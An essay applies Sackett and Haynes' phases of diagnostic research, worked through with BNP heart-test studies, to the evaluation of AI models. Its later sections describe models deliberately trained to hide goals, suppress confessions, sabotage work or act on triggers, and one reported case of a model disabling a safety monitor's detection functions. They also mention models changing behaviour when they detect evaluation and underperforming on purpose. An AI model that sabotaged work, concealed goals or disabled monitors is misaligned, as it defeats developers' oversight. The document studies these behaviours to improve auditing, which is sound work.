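# Applying Sackett and Haynes' four phases of diagnostic research to AI evaluations

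## The four questions and the blood test that illustrates them

The four phases of diagnostic research sort studies of medical tests by the question each study can answer. David Sackett and Brian Haynes (2002), two clinical epidemiologists working in Ontario, set them out in a short *BMJ* article, *The architecture of diagnostic research*. The phases help explain a common problem, in which a new test does very well in its first study but turns out to be nearly useless in ordinary practice. This can happen even when the first study contains no mistakes, because that study compared people who were plainly ill with people who were plainly well, whereas doctors order tests for people who might be either.

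*Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests* (Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt, 2009) mentions several medical tests that spread too early, including the dexamethasone suppression test for depression, the carcinoembryonic antigen test for colon cancer and a radioactive scan for clots in the leg veins. As a result, patients get wrong diagnoses, late treatment, or unnecessary treatment that may be dangerous.

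AI developers and outside testers now use tests to judge AI models, and here too a good study of a test doesn't always mean the test is useful. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare what AI models can do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could contribute to serious harm, for example in biology or hacking. Sackett and Haynes wrote about neither, and their scheme is easiest to learn from their own example, a blood test for a weak heart.

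The left ventricle is the heart chamber that pumps blood to the body. When it weakens, a condition called left ventricular dysfunction, the patient may become breathless and tired, with swollen ankles. Many people with healthy ventricles have the same symptoms for other reasons. Doctors can usually distinguish the two groups with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, but this requires a machine and a trained operator. B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP) is a hormone that the heart releases under strain, and a laboratory can measure it in an ordinary blood sample. If a high BNP level reliably indicated a weak ventricle, family doctors could do without many of the scans.

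Five terms are enough to follow what happened to this idea:

- The **test under study** is the procedure whose worth is in question. Here it is the BNP measurement together with its cut-off, the level above which a doctor treats the result as abnormal.
- The **target condition** is the state of affairs the test is meant to reveal, here left ventricular dysfunction.
- The **reference standard** is the best available independent way of finding out whether the target condition is present, here the echocardiogram.
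- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears.

A test needs both sensitivity and specificity. Flagging everybody gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, and moving the cut-off up or down generally raises one and lowers the other.

The table below lists Sackett and Haynes' four questions, slightly reworded. The last column gives the phase of drug development with the same number, as Lijmer and colleagues describe it.

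| Phase | Question about the test | Whom the study tests | Drug trial of the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Do results in people with the target condition differ from results in normal people? | People known to be ill and people known to be well | Safety, tolerability and what the body does with the drug |
| II | Are people with certain results more likely to have the condition than people with other results? | Often the same people as in Phase I | Small study for a first estimate of the effect |
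| III | Among people in whom it is reasonable to suspect the condition, does the result separate those who have it from those who do not? | People whose condition is still in doubt | Randomised trials of how patients fare |
| IV | Do people who undergo the test fare better than similar people who do not? | People whom chance assigns to the test or to some other test or none | Long-term effects and side effects once the drug is on the market |

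Sackett and Haynes' phase numbers can confuse readers who know drug trials, where the same numbers refer to different kinds of study. A Phase III drug trial randomises patients and measures their health, while a Phase III study of a diagnostic test normally randomises nobody and measures only how often the test is right. Randomised trials of diagnostic tests come in Phase IV.

### From perfect separation to a specificity of 34%

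In the Phase I example, investigators at a British university hospital measured a precursor of BNP in a convenience sample of normal people and patients with various combinations of high blood pressure, a thickened ventricle and left ventricular dysfunction. The two groups' median levels were far apart and their ranges did not overlap, so any cut-off in the gap would have classified everyone in the study correctly. The investigators concluded that the test was "a useful diagnostic aid for left ventricular dysfunction". Their data did not support that conclusion, because the study included no patients whose diagnosis was still uncertain.

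In Phase II, researchers start from a test result and ask how likely the condition is, as a doctor has to, rather than starting from the condition and looking at the results, as in Phase I. Sackett and Haynes illustrated it with work from a Belgian university hospital. The groups and the conclusion they quote match those of *Cardiac natriuretic peptides for diagnosis and risk stratification in heart failure* (1998), a study of 160 people. Of these, 27 were normal subjects, 32 had coronary artery disease but a ventricle that still pumped normally, and 101 had chronic heart failure. The investigators graded the heart failure from I to IV on the New York Heart Association's scale, which is based on how far symptoms limit the patient. There were 61 patients in the two milder classes and 40 in the two severe ones, and BNP rose with severity.

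With individual results like these, one can pick the cut-off that best separates patients with severe disease from normal people, then count how many people it misclassifies. Sackett and Haynes called the outcome extremely encouraging. The test looked good enough both to rule the condition out when BNP was low, which takes high sensitivity, and to rule it in when BNP was high, which takes high specificity. They then asked whether the outcome was too encouraging, because everyone in the comparison already had an established diagnosis and only the two extremes were compared. If "severe" meant the two upper classes of the 1998 study, the calculation used 67 of the 160 participants and left out the 61 patients with milder heart failure, who are surely harder to tell from healthy people.

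The results for one of the omitted groups favour BNP. The 1998 study found that BNP could not distinguish normal subjects from coronary patients whose ventricles pumped normally. This is the right result for a test of ventricular weakness, since coronary disease alone should not make it positive. Comparing only the two extremes hides this strength of the test as well as its possible weakness.

In the harder study that followed, Landray and colleagues (2000) invited general practitioners in their area to refer patients with suspected heart failure, and 126 patients came. All of them had both a BNP measurement and an echocardiogram, regardless of the first result, and whoever assessed one test did not know the result of the other. About a third had left ventricular dysfunction. At a cut-off of 17.9 picograms of BNP per millilitre of blood, the sensitivity was 88% and the specificity 34%.

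The first figure is respectable, but the second means that the test flagged two out of three patients whose ventricle was normal. Before the blood test, a patient in this clinic had about a one in three chance of having the condition. After a high result the chance was about 40%, and after a low one it was still about 15%. These are small changes for a test that had once separated the ill from the well without error. Landray and colleagues concluded that routine measurement "would be unlikely to improve the diagnosis" of the condition in the community.

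These studies measured the same hormone in different kinds of people. Patients without dysfunction in the referral clinic had symptoms that made a doctor think of heart failure, unlike the healthy volunteers in the earlier work. Age, kidney disease and heart rhythm disturbances can all raise BNP in someone whose left ventricle contracts normally. The patients with dysfunction presumably included mild cases, and the Belgian figures suggest that mild cases have lower levels. BNP levels in the two groups would therefore have been closer together, making a cut-off less accurate at separating them.

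### A second referral study with a better result

The 34% does not settle how accurate BNP is. *Value of natriuretic peptides in assessment of patients with possible new heart failure in primary care* (1997), published three years earlier, also tested people whose diagnosis was in doubt, and BNP did very well. Of the 106 patients with BNP results, 29 had heart failure. The geometric mean BNP level was 63.9 picomoles per litre in those with heart failure and 13.9 in the rest. *Biochemical diagnosis of ventricular dysfunction in elderly patients in general practice* (Smith and colleagues, 2000) reports that BNP had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 84% in the 1997 study.

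Two Phase III studies of the same hormone, both on patients from general practice, differ by fifty percentage points in specificity, and the cut-off may explain part of the difference. The 1997 study used 22.2 picomoles per litre, which is about 77 picograms per millilitre, more than four times Landray and colleagues' figure. (The conversion is rough because laboratory methods differ.) A higher cut-off gives more healthy people a negative result, but it also misses more sick people. Yet the 1997 study had the better sensitivity too, so the cut-off cannot be the whole explanation.

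The investigators had also chosen that cut-off from their own results, so that 98% of the patients below it would be free of heart failure. Sackett and Haynes specifically warn that investigators who do this will naturally choose a cut-off that makes the test look good in their own patients, and that it will do "a little or a lot worse" in a second group. They say a promising test's true accuracy is unknown until one or more independent studies have evaluated it.

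The two studies also looked for different conditions. In the 1997 study, the reference standard was a panel of three cardiologists, who used the clinical assessment, chest X-ray and echocardiogram to decide whether the patient had heart failure. Landray and colleagues looked for a weak left ventricle on the echocardiogram. A patient can have heart failure even though the ventricle contracts normally, and a weak ventricle can go unnoticed for years. BNP may track heart failure better than it tracks a weak ventricle. The published figures do not show how much of the gap is due to this, to the choice of cut-off or to differences between the patients.

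A test's accuracy varies from one group of people to the next, even with a fixed cut-off, so the question has to be asked again for each population. Smith and colleagues measured BNP in an unselected group of elderly people, most of whom had given doctors no reason to suspect disease. Goyder, Roalfe and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic accuracy of natriuretic peptide screening for left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, still described the evidence on using the hormone for community screening as mixed and the international guidelines as divided. Sackett and Haynes give a starker case, in which a sign of appendicitis helps family doctors but is worthless on the surgical ward.

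Their BNP example stops at Phase III, and they describe only what it would take to answer the fourth question. Sometimes the benefit of a test is self-evident, as when a correct diagnosis leads straight to a life-saving treatment. A Phase III study can also provide limited evidence about outcomes if it confirmed that patients were free of the disease by withholding treatment and seeing that they stayed well. For most tests, especially those that look for early disease in people without symptoms, Sackett and Haynes saw no substitute for randomly assigning patients to the test or to something else and following them up. Accuracy alone is not enough to show a benefit, because a correct result doesn't help the patient if it leads to no treatment.

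### What each phase costs and what it permits

The four questions run roughly from least to most expensive to answer. A Phase I study is quick and fairly cheap because a hospital already has patients with a firm diagnosis, and healthy volunteers are easy to find. Phase II may cost little more than a new analysis, since it can often use the same data. Phase III is the first expensive phase, because investigators must recruit patients as they arrive, before anyone knows their diagnosis, and give all of them the reference standard, including those with a reassuring result on the cheap test. In the BNP study, all 126 patients needed an echocardiogram. Phase IV requires two groups of patients and enough time for differences in their health to appear.

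A negative result in Phase I therefore saves a lot of money, because distinguishing the plainly ill from the plainly well is the easiest task for a diagnostic test. If BNP levels had been similar in people with heart failure and in healthy volunteers, no cut-off could have separated the two groups, and there would have been little point in measuring the hormone in breathless patients whose diagnosis was less clear. This inference holds only if the study was large enough to detect a difference and the patients really had the condition. A positive result carries much less weight, because even a mediocre test can pass such an easy trial.

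Sackett and Haynes hold that the first two phases tell us nothing about how to treat patients. A doctor needs to know what a test result means for someone with this patient's complaints, and neither phase has tested such people. The investigators also chose how many ill and how many well people to recruit, so the share of ill people among those with high results partly reflects that choice. Phase I studies can still teach something about the mechanism of a disease, and a Phase II study shows whether a test has promise under ideal conditions. Sackett and Haynes write that such studies do no harm as long as neither their writers nor their readers make claims about routine practice, but the Phase I investigators had made such a claim when they called the test useful.

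### Other schemes and other numbers

Sackett and Haynes' scheme is one of many. Lijmer and colleagues found 19 in the medical literature, published between 1978 and 2007. Most begin with a technical phase, for instance checking whether the test gives the same reading twice. They then cover accuracy, followed by whether the result changes what the doctor thinks, which treatment the patient gets and how the patient fares. Some add the costs and benefits to society. The best known, which Fryback and Thornbury proposed for medical imaging in 1991, has six levels.

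Sackett and Haynes' version is lopsided by comparison. Three of its four phases concern accuracy, and it has no technical phase and no phase for the doctor's thinking or choice of treatment. A few other schemes also divide accuracy into stages, but most make their finer distinctions elsewhere. The extra accuracy phases are useful when an impressive accuracy figure may have come from the wrong subjects, since a scheme with a single level for accuracy can group the British hospital's convenience samples with Landray and colleagues' referred patients. Reviewers have used the phases for this kind of sorting. *The clinical utility of routine spinal radiographs by chiropractors* (2020), for example, assigns each diagnostic study it covers to one of the four. Lijmer and colleagues doubt that a test has to pass through the phases in order.

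Researchers have not agreed on how to number the phases. Lijmer and colleagues suspect this is because tests, unlike drugs, have lacked a strong regulator to impose a numbering. Gluud and Gluud (2005) also count four phases but stay closer to the drug model, putting all the accuracy studies in phase II and the randomised trial in phase III. A "phase III diagnostic study" may therefore be a blind comparison with a reference standard or a randomised trial, depending on whom the writer follows.

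Haynes and You (2008), in a book chapter also called *The Architecture of Diagnostic Research*, kept the original four questions and added a fifth, Phase V, about whether using the test leads to better health outcomes at an acceptable cost. An expensive test that improves patients' health a little may pass Phase IV and fail Phase V.

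## Defining the test, the condition and the reference standard for an AI evaluation

The two referral studies of BNP looked for different conditions, and readers can tell only because the investigators stated what they were looking for. Evaluators of AI systems often don't do this. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on AI systems already in use, describes the recurring mistake of starting with the available data instead of the decision the evaluation should support.

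Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, provide a form for writing the question down first. An estimand is an exact description of the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. For a diagnostic test it has five attributes:

- the population, meaning the people on whom doctors will use the test;
- the target condition;
- the test under study, including the rule that turns a reading into a verdict;
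- the accuracy measure, such as sensitivity and specificity;
- the strategy for interfering events, which are things that happen before or during the test and distort its result or prevent one.

No published work appears to have applied Sackett and Haynes' four phases to AI evaluations, so the mapping here is an analogy untried in practice. It treats the AI as the patient, whereas in medical research on AI, the AI is usually the test and the patient is a person.

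Interfering events are the least familiar item on the form. Fierenz and colleagues illustrate them with a hypothetical study of 200 people with suspected lung cancer, 40 of whom have it. Some cough during the CT scan and blur the image. If the radiologist reads the blurred images like any others, sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 90%. If the hospital treats a cough as a positive result, because coughing can be a symptom, sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 69%. If the investigators count every cough as a wrong answer, sensitivity is 30% and specificity is 69%. The patients are the same in all three cases, so readers need to know how the study counted coughs to interpret the percentages.

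Refusals cause the same problem in AI evaluations. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 refused every task in 12 of 32 task families, some tasks in 4 and none in 16. It gives the model no overall score, and it distinguishes a score that counts refusals as zero from a measure of how well the model does when it answers. Dropping the refused tasks can also distort a comparison. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' work, one grader declined a quarter of the items of one type and another declined none of them, so scores on the answered items would compare the two graders on different material.

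### Three evaluations on the form

The table shows the form filled in for three invented evaluations. In the first, a company uses a coding benchmark to choose a programming tool. In the second, a developer uses a biology evaluation to decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards. In the third, auditors look for hidden goals, meaning aims that a model pursues and conceals from its developer.

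| Attribute | Coding benchmark | Biology evaluation | Audit for hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Tools on the company's shortlist, set up as its programmers will use them | The developer's new models, before release | Models that have finished ordinary training and await release |
| Target condition | The company's reviewers would accept at least half of the tool's code changes | The model would raise a novice's chance of completing a specified dangerous task by more than an agreed amount | The model pursues a goal that its developer did not intend, and conceals it |
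| Test under study | The benchmark's tasks and grader, with a minimum score | Harmless stand-in tasks, a method for drawing out the model's best work, and a threshold | A fixed procedure with set time and access, and a rule for reaching a verdict |
| Accuracy measure | Share of tools above the minimum score that prove good enough | Sensitivity first, because a miss is the costlier error | Sensitivity and specificity |
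| Interfering events | A refusal or time-out counts as a failed task | For a refusal, estimate what the model would have done without it | If the model recognises the audit, the verdict stands |

Somebody has to choose the thresholds "at least half" and "an agreed amount", because an accuracy study can't determine them. The company must weigh the time its reviewers lose on bad code, and the biology team must decide how much added risk it would accept.

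The first two columns treat refusals in opposite ways because the decisions differ. A programmer whose tool refuses gets no code, whatever the tool could have written. The biology team has to consider that someone could steal the model or talk it out of refusing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, note that evaluators may need a version without safety training, and permission to train it further, even if the public gets only monitored access. If the developer had asked whether its existing safeguards were good enough, each refusal should have counted as it occurred. In the audit, the verdict stands because auditors of real models will face the same problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which models changed their behaviour after recognising an evaluation.

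Evaluators can easily write the test into the row for the condition. In the usual dangerous-capability evaluation, as Barnett and Thiergart describe it, evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and trigger a precaution if it can. The proxy tasks belong to the test. If the form gave "can answer questions about laboratory methods" as the target condition, the evaluation would be accurate by definition, and evaluators would learn nothing about novices from it. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if a model that fails it would certainly fail at the dangerous task too. In diagnostic terms, this assumes a sensitivity of 100%.

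### What counts as the patient

In medicine it is obvious what the patient is, but in AI evaluation at least four things could fill that role. An evaluator might study a model's weights, which are the numbers set by training; a system, which is a model together with its tools, instructions and safeguards; single responses; or a deployment, in which particular people use a system for particular work. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting evaluations, makes much the same distinctions, with separate labels for the model, the system, the outputs and the environment.

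What counts as the patient in an AI evaluation depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. A company buying a system should test that system. A developer worried about theft of its model should test the weights, while one worried about misuse of its product should test the product with its safeguards on. For a filter that blocks harmful answers one at a time, the patient is a single response.

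Describing a system takes more than a model's name. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, identifies each system by eight attributes, including the model version, the provider that runs it, the numerical precision, the reasoning effort and the tools. Half of the systems it covers have no score for the model alone. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) predicts that isolating the core model will become impractical, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work internally.

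An evaluator also cannot test the weights alone and then add a standard correction for the surrounding software. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the same software raised one model's score to the top of a scale and left another model's score unchanged.

The choice of patient also determines how many patients a study has. If an evaluator collects 1,000 responses from one model, the study has 1,000 subjects, though related ones, when the test is a filter that assesses single responses, but only one subject when the test is an audit that assesses models. More prompts would measure that model more precisely but would not show how often the audit errs on other models, just as measuring one patient's BNP a thousand times would not show how often the test misses heart failure in other people.

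Testing more models helps less than it seems to, because many of them are related. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, call models a family when they share central parts of their training recipe, and note that samples often stay small because few large models exist. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Two models from Meta's Llama family did so 97% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

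*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Both studies also concern the models' own mistakes, not an audit's mistakes about the models. Still, an audit that one model can fool will probably fail on closely related models too.

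A formula from survey statistics gives an idea of the cost. If *n* models fall into families of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between the test's results on two members of a family, the effective number of independent subjects is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 20 models in four families of five, with an assumed ρ of 0.8, the denominator is 4.2, so the 20 models provide about as much information as five unrelated ones. Suppose all 20 have hidden goals and the audit flags every one. If the models were independent, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the audit's sensitivity is at least 86%. With only five independent models, that lower bound falls to 55%.

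Adding families helps by making the average more precise, but as König and colleagues describe, that average can hide differences between families, and the evaluator may care about only one. Confirming that two models come from separate training runs is not enough either. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a statistical test that counts two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if they learned from the same data by the same method. The test is useful for detecting a copied model, but two models that pass may still share most of their weaknesses.

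### Where a reference standard could come from

Sackett and Haynes ask for a blind and independent comparison like Landray and colleagues', in which every patient had the scan whatever the blood test showed. Fierenz and colleagues leave the reference standard off their form because the question concerns the condition, and the standard is only the tool a study uses to find it. Two studies with different standards can therefore address the same question. If the standard is imperfect, a study shows how well two methods agree, but not that one of them is right.

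For coding, the benchmark's own grader cannot serve as the reference standard, because it is part of the test under study. It can also pass wrong code and reject correct code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, cites an audit in which about one in five "solved" code changes were wrong but had passed weak tests. In an analysis of coding evaluations, OpenAI warns that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

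The judgement of the code's maintainers is a better candidate for the reference standard. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. Their decisions were noisy, and they approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. After METR adjusted for this noise, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated grader.

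METR's comparison was blind to authorship but not independent in Sackett and Haynes' sense, because the maintainers knew that the changes had passed an automated grader. METR mostly assumed that the maintainers would reject changes that had failed. A check of 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, found one problem where the grader had rejected valid work. The study therefore provides good evidence on how far to trust a pass, but little evidence on how much acceptable work the grader rejects. It also covered only single code changes from five models. A company choosing between tools would need the same kind of review for each tool on its shortlist.

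Records of ordinary work cost less than paid reviewers, but they can be a poor reference standard. Hua (2026) used the 19 days in June 2026 when a US export order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 (*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*). Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. Hua followed 297 of these users on the code-sharing site GitHub and counted how many of their proposed changes entered the project within a week. The share was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

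The benchmark lead seems to have brought very little benefit. However, Hua also looked at who had accepted the changes. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% were merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from any other account. More than nine in ten changes were accepted whichever model the programmer used. A standard that nearly every change meets cannot separate good tools from bad ones, so the small difference is weak evidence that the two models were equally useful.

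The biology evaluation can't measure its condition directly, because nobody can let novices attempt an attack and count the successes. The nearest substitute is an uplift trial, which randomly assigns who gets the model for a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. A panel of biologists could instead read the model's answers and judge how much they would help, as three cardiologists settled the diagnosis in the 1997 BNP study. This is cheaper, but the panel would be guessing how novices behave. The panel should also not see the model's score on the proxy tasks.

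Replacing the panel with another AI model would be even cheaper but considerably riskier, because an AI judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues tried AI models as judges of other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Hidden goals are the hardest condition to set a reference standard for. Researchers know the answer when they have trained a goal into a model on purpose, but nobody knows it for a model that has come out of ordinary training. Medical researchers have a few ways to proceed without a single trustworthy standard. One is to combine several imperfect methods under a rule fixed in advance, which Fierenz and colleagues call a composite. For instance, a goal might count as present if two of three teams find it, with one team working from the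 training data, one from the model's internal activity and one from its behaviour in use. The audit under study must not be among the three, because it would then be judged partly against its own result.

Another way to establish whether the condition is present is to wait and see if it shows itself. In the appendicitis study that Sackett and Haynes describe, patients who had no operation counted as free of the disease if they got better by themselves. The AI equivalent would be months of closely monitored use without an incident. Waiting is less reliable for AI, because appendicitis usually shows itself within days, while a concealed goal might surface only in rare circumstances or never.

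An evaluator can also narrow the condition to something checkable, such as whether the model breaks a specified rule when its input suggests that nobody is watching. This may be the most practical option, provided that the final report also names the narrower condition. If none of these is feasible, the evaluator can still publish how often the audit raises a flag and how well it agrees with other methods, but figures for sensitivity and specificity would have no basis.

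### Whether a benchmark diagnoses anything

One may object that this misdescribes benchmarks, because skill at programming or biology, unlike the presence of cancer, comes in degrees, and a benchmark measures it as a thermometer measures temperature. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, defend a view of this kind and compare benchmarks to psychological tests. They give three requirements for a score to be a fair estimate of how a model would do on new tasks of the same kind, and none involves a condition or a cut-off. The test items must be independent of the model, so that it has not trained on them; they must be drawn independently from a single distribution of tasks; and there must be enough of them.

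The description is accurate, but it also fits BNP, since a BNP level is a number and ventricles weaken by degrees. The diagnostic question arose because doctors had to decide whom to send for a scan, which requires a cutoff. Benchmark scores also inform decisions of this kind. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark, gives each system a single overall grade to support yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release or buy it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Models in the high-risk class are subject to many more obligations. When a decision depends on a score threshold, some models will be misclassified, and the people affected need to know how often.

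A threshold also hides the difference between a model just above it and one far above it, and it applies only to its own benchmark. *Vibe Coding* puts Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, so a company that adopts any tool above 85% would accept it on one benchmark and reject it on the other. Researchers who only want to follow progress from year to year have no decision to make, so the thermometer is the better comparison for them, and adding a cut-off would lose information.

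The main alternative to the diagnostic framing is validity theory, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt. It comes from psychological and educational testing and concerns what justifies an inference from a test score. One school treats validity as a property of the test, which is valid if the trait it is meant to measure causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow the other school, which treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation or use of the scores. In their procedure, researchers state the inference they want to draw, list the conditions it requires, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

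Validity theory handles some questions better than the four phases do. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which one can observe directly, from a construct, which one can't. In their example, a system's success on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad supports the claim that it can solve textbook exercises in linear algebra far better than the claim that it reasons like a human expert. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) raises a similar point about programming, where a pass rate reflects broad engineering skill only if the tasks cover what engineers do. Sackett and Haynes did not need to ask such questions because cardiologists had already agreed on what a weak ventricle was. There is no agreed definition of "hidden goal", so an evaluator will need validity theory to fill in the row for the target condition well.

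Sackett and Haynes' phases are more specific about whom to test than criterion validity is, although it is the closest match to a diagnostic accuracy study among the five kinds of validity that Salaudeen and colleagues list. A score has criterion validity if it agrees with an accepted standard or predicts a later outcome. A benchmark can do well on this across models ranging from very weak to very strong and still fail to separate the two good tools left on a company's shortlist.

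## Phase I: comparing known cases with known non-cases

A Phase I study of an AI evaluation needs one group of subjects known to have the target condition and another known to lack it. The evaluator gives both groups the same test, with the same prompts, tools and time limit, and makes sure the scorer doesn't know which group each subject is in. The evaluator then compares the two groups' scores.

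In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison to test the audit that Anthropic runs on its models before release. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five and wrote reports. A researcher who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, and who did not know which models were saboteurs, then had two hours to identify them and classified all five models correctly.

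Someone who knew that there were three saboteurs would get all five verdicts right one time in ten by guessing, so the correct verdicts prove little on their own. The transcripts are more convincing. In one, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor responded by making its detection functions return nothing. Still, nobody had trained the saboteurs to evade an audit. The agent's summaries and average scores also revealed only one of the three, and the researcher found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts. The result therefore applies to the agent and the researcher working together, not to the agent alone.

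### Measuring how far apart the groups are

Suppose an audit gives each of ten models a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The five models with a hidden goal score 9, 8, 6, 4 and 3, and the five without one score 7, 5, 2, 2 and 1. The accuracy of the audit depends on the cut-off:

| Flag every model that scores at least | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 100% |
| 6 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% |

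A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every possible cut-off as a point, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the share of non-cases that test positive (100% minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, counting a tie as half. The ten models form 25 such pairs, and the model with the hidden goal scores higher in 20 of them, so the area is 0.8. A test that does no better than chance has an area of 0.5, and a test that separates the groups completely, as BNP did in its first study, has an area of 1.

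With only ten models, the figure is very rough, and its 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 1. The area also averages over cut-offs that nobody would use. An evaluator who must not miss a hidden goal should look at the last row of the table, where the audit catches every model that has one but also flags two of the five clean models.

### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers who study hidden goals usually have to create their own cases, which also helps them control other differences between models, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes. A model that researchers have deliberately given a bad behaviour is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology.

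The easiest way to make a known case is to write the behaviour into the model's instructions. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates tests for a behaviour the researcher names. Anthropic reports that, for nine out of ten behaviours, Bloom could distinguish Claude models instructed to show the behaviour from ordinary ones. For the tenth, self-promotion, a manual check showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. The supposed non-case therefore had the condition too, and Bloom's finding of no difference was correct.

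Training the behaviour into the model takes more work but allows a harder test. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which one group trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams then investigated without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective. *AuditBench* contrasts this with a game by Taylor and colleagues, in which access to a model's inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

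All four teams examined the same model, so three successes out of four don't establish a sensitivity of 75%. The game doesn't show how many other hidden objectives the teams would miss, or how often they would report one in a model that has none.

Human teams also can't replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes using AI agents instead. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Another agent, which builds tests for a behaviour chosen in advance, distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Of these three figures, only the 88% comes from comparing cases with non-cases.

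### AuditBench

AuditBench uses 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues made each by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others need a trigger. For example, one assistant favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives uncritical praise only to researchers from Anthropic.

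Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with as many ordinary ones, and the rest on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the assistant had shown the behaviour. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers used an automated interrogator to extract confessions and had another AI model rewrite the answers to remove them. They then trained half of the models on the rewritten answers alone and gave the other half the original confessions as well, as examples of what not to say. The two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of suppressing confessions produced four models for each behaviour.

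Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stricter training cut the confession rate from about 51% of test prompts to about 2% in models taught by documents, and from about 9% to about 1% in models taught by demonstrations.

An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and the table shows its success rates with additional tools.

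| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The model writes the user's message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The auditor supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | The agent has to write all the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
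| Petri | The agent reads reports from an automated tester with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The auditor shifts the model's internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The helper is a second AI model that writes many varied inputs at once. Without the helper, the agent often neglected a good tool, and it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. User sampling, which makes a model write the user's side of the conversation, can reveal what triggers a behaviour. The model that praised Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model.

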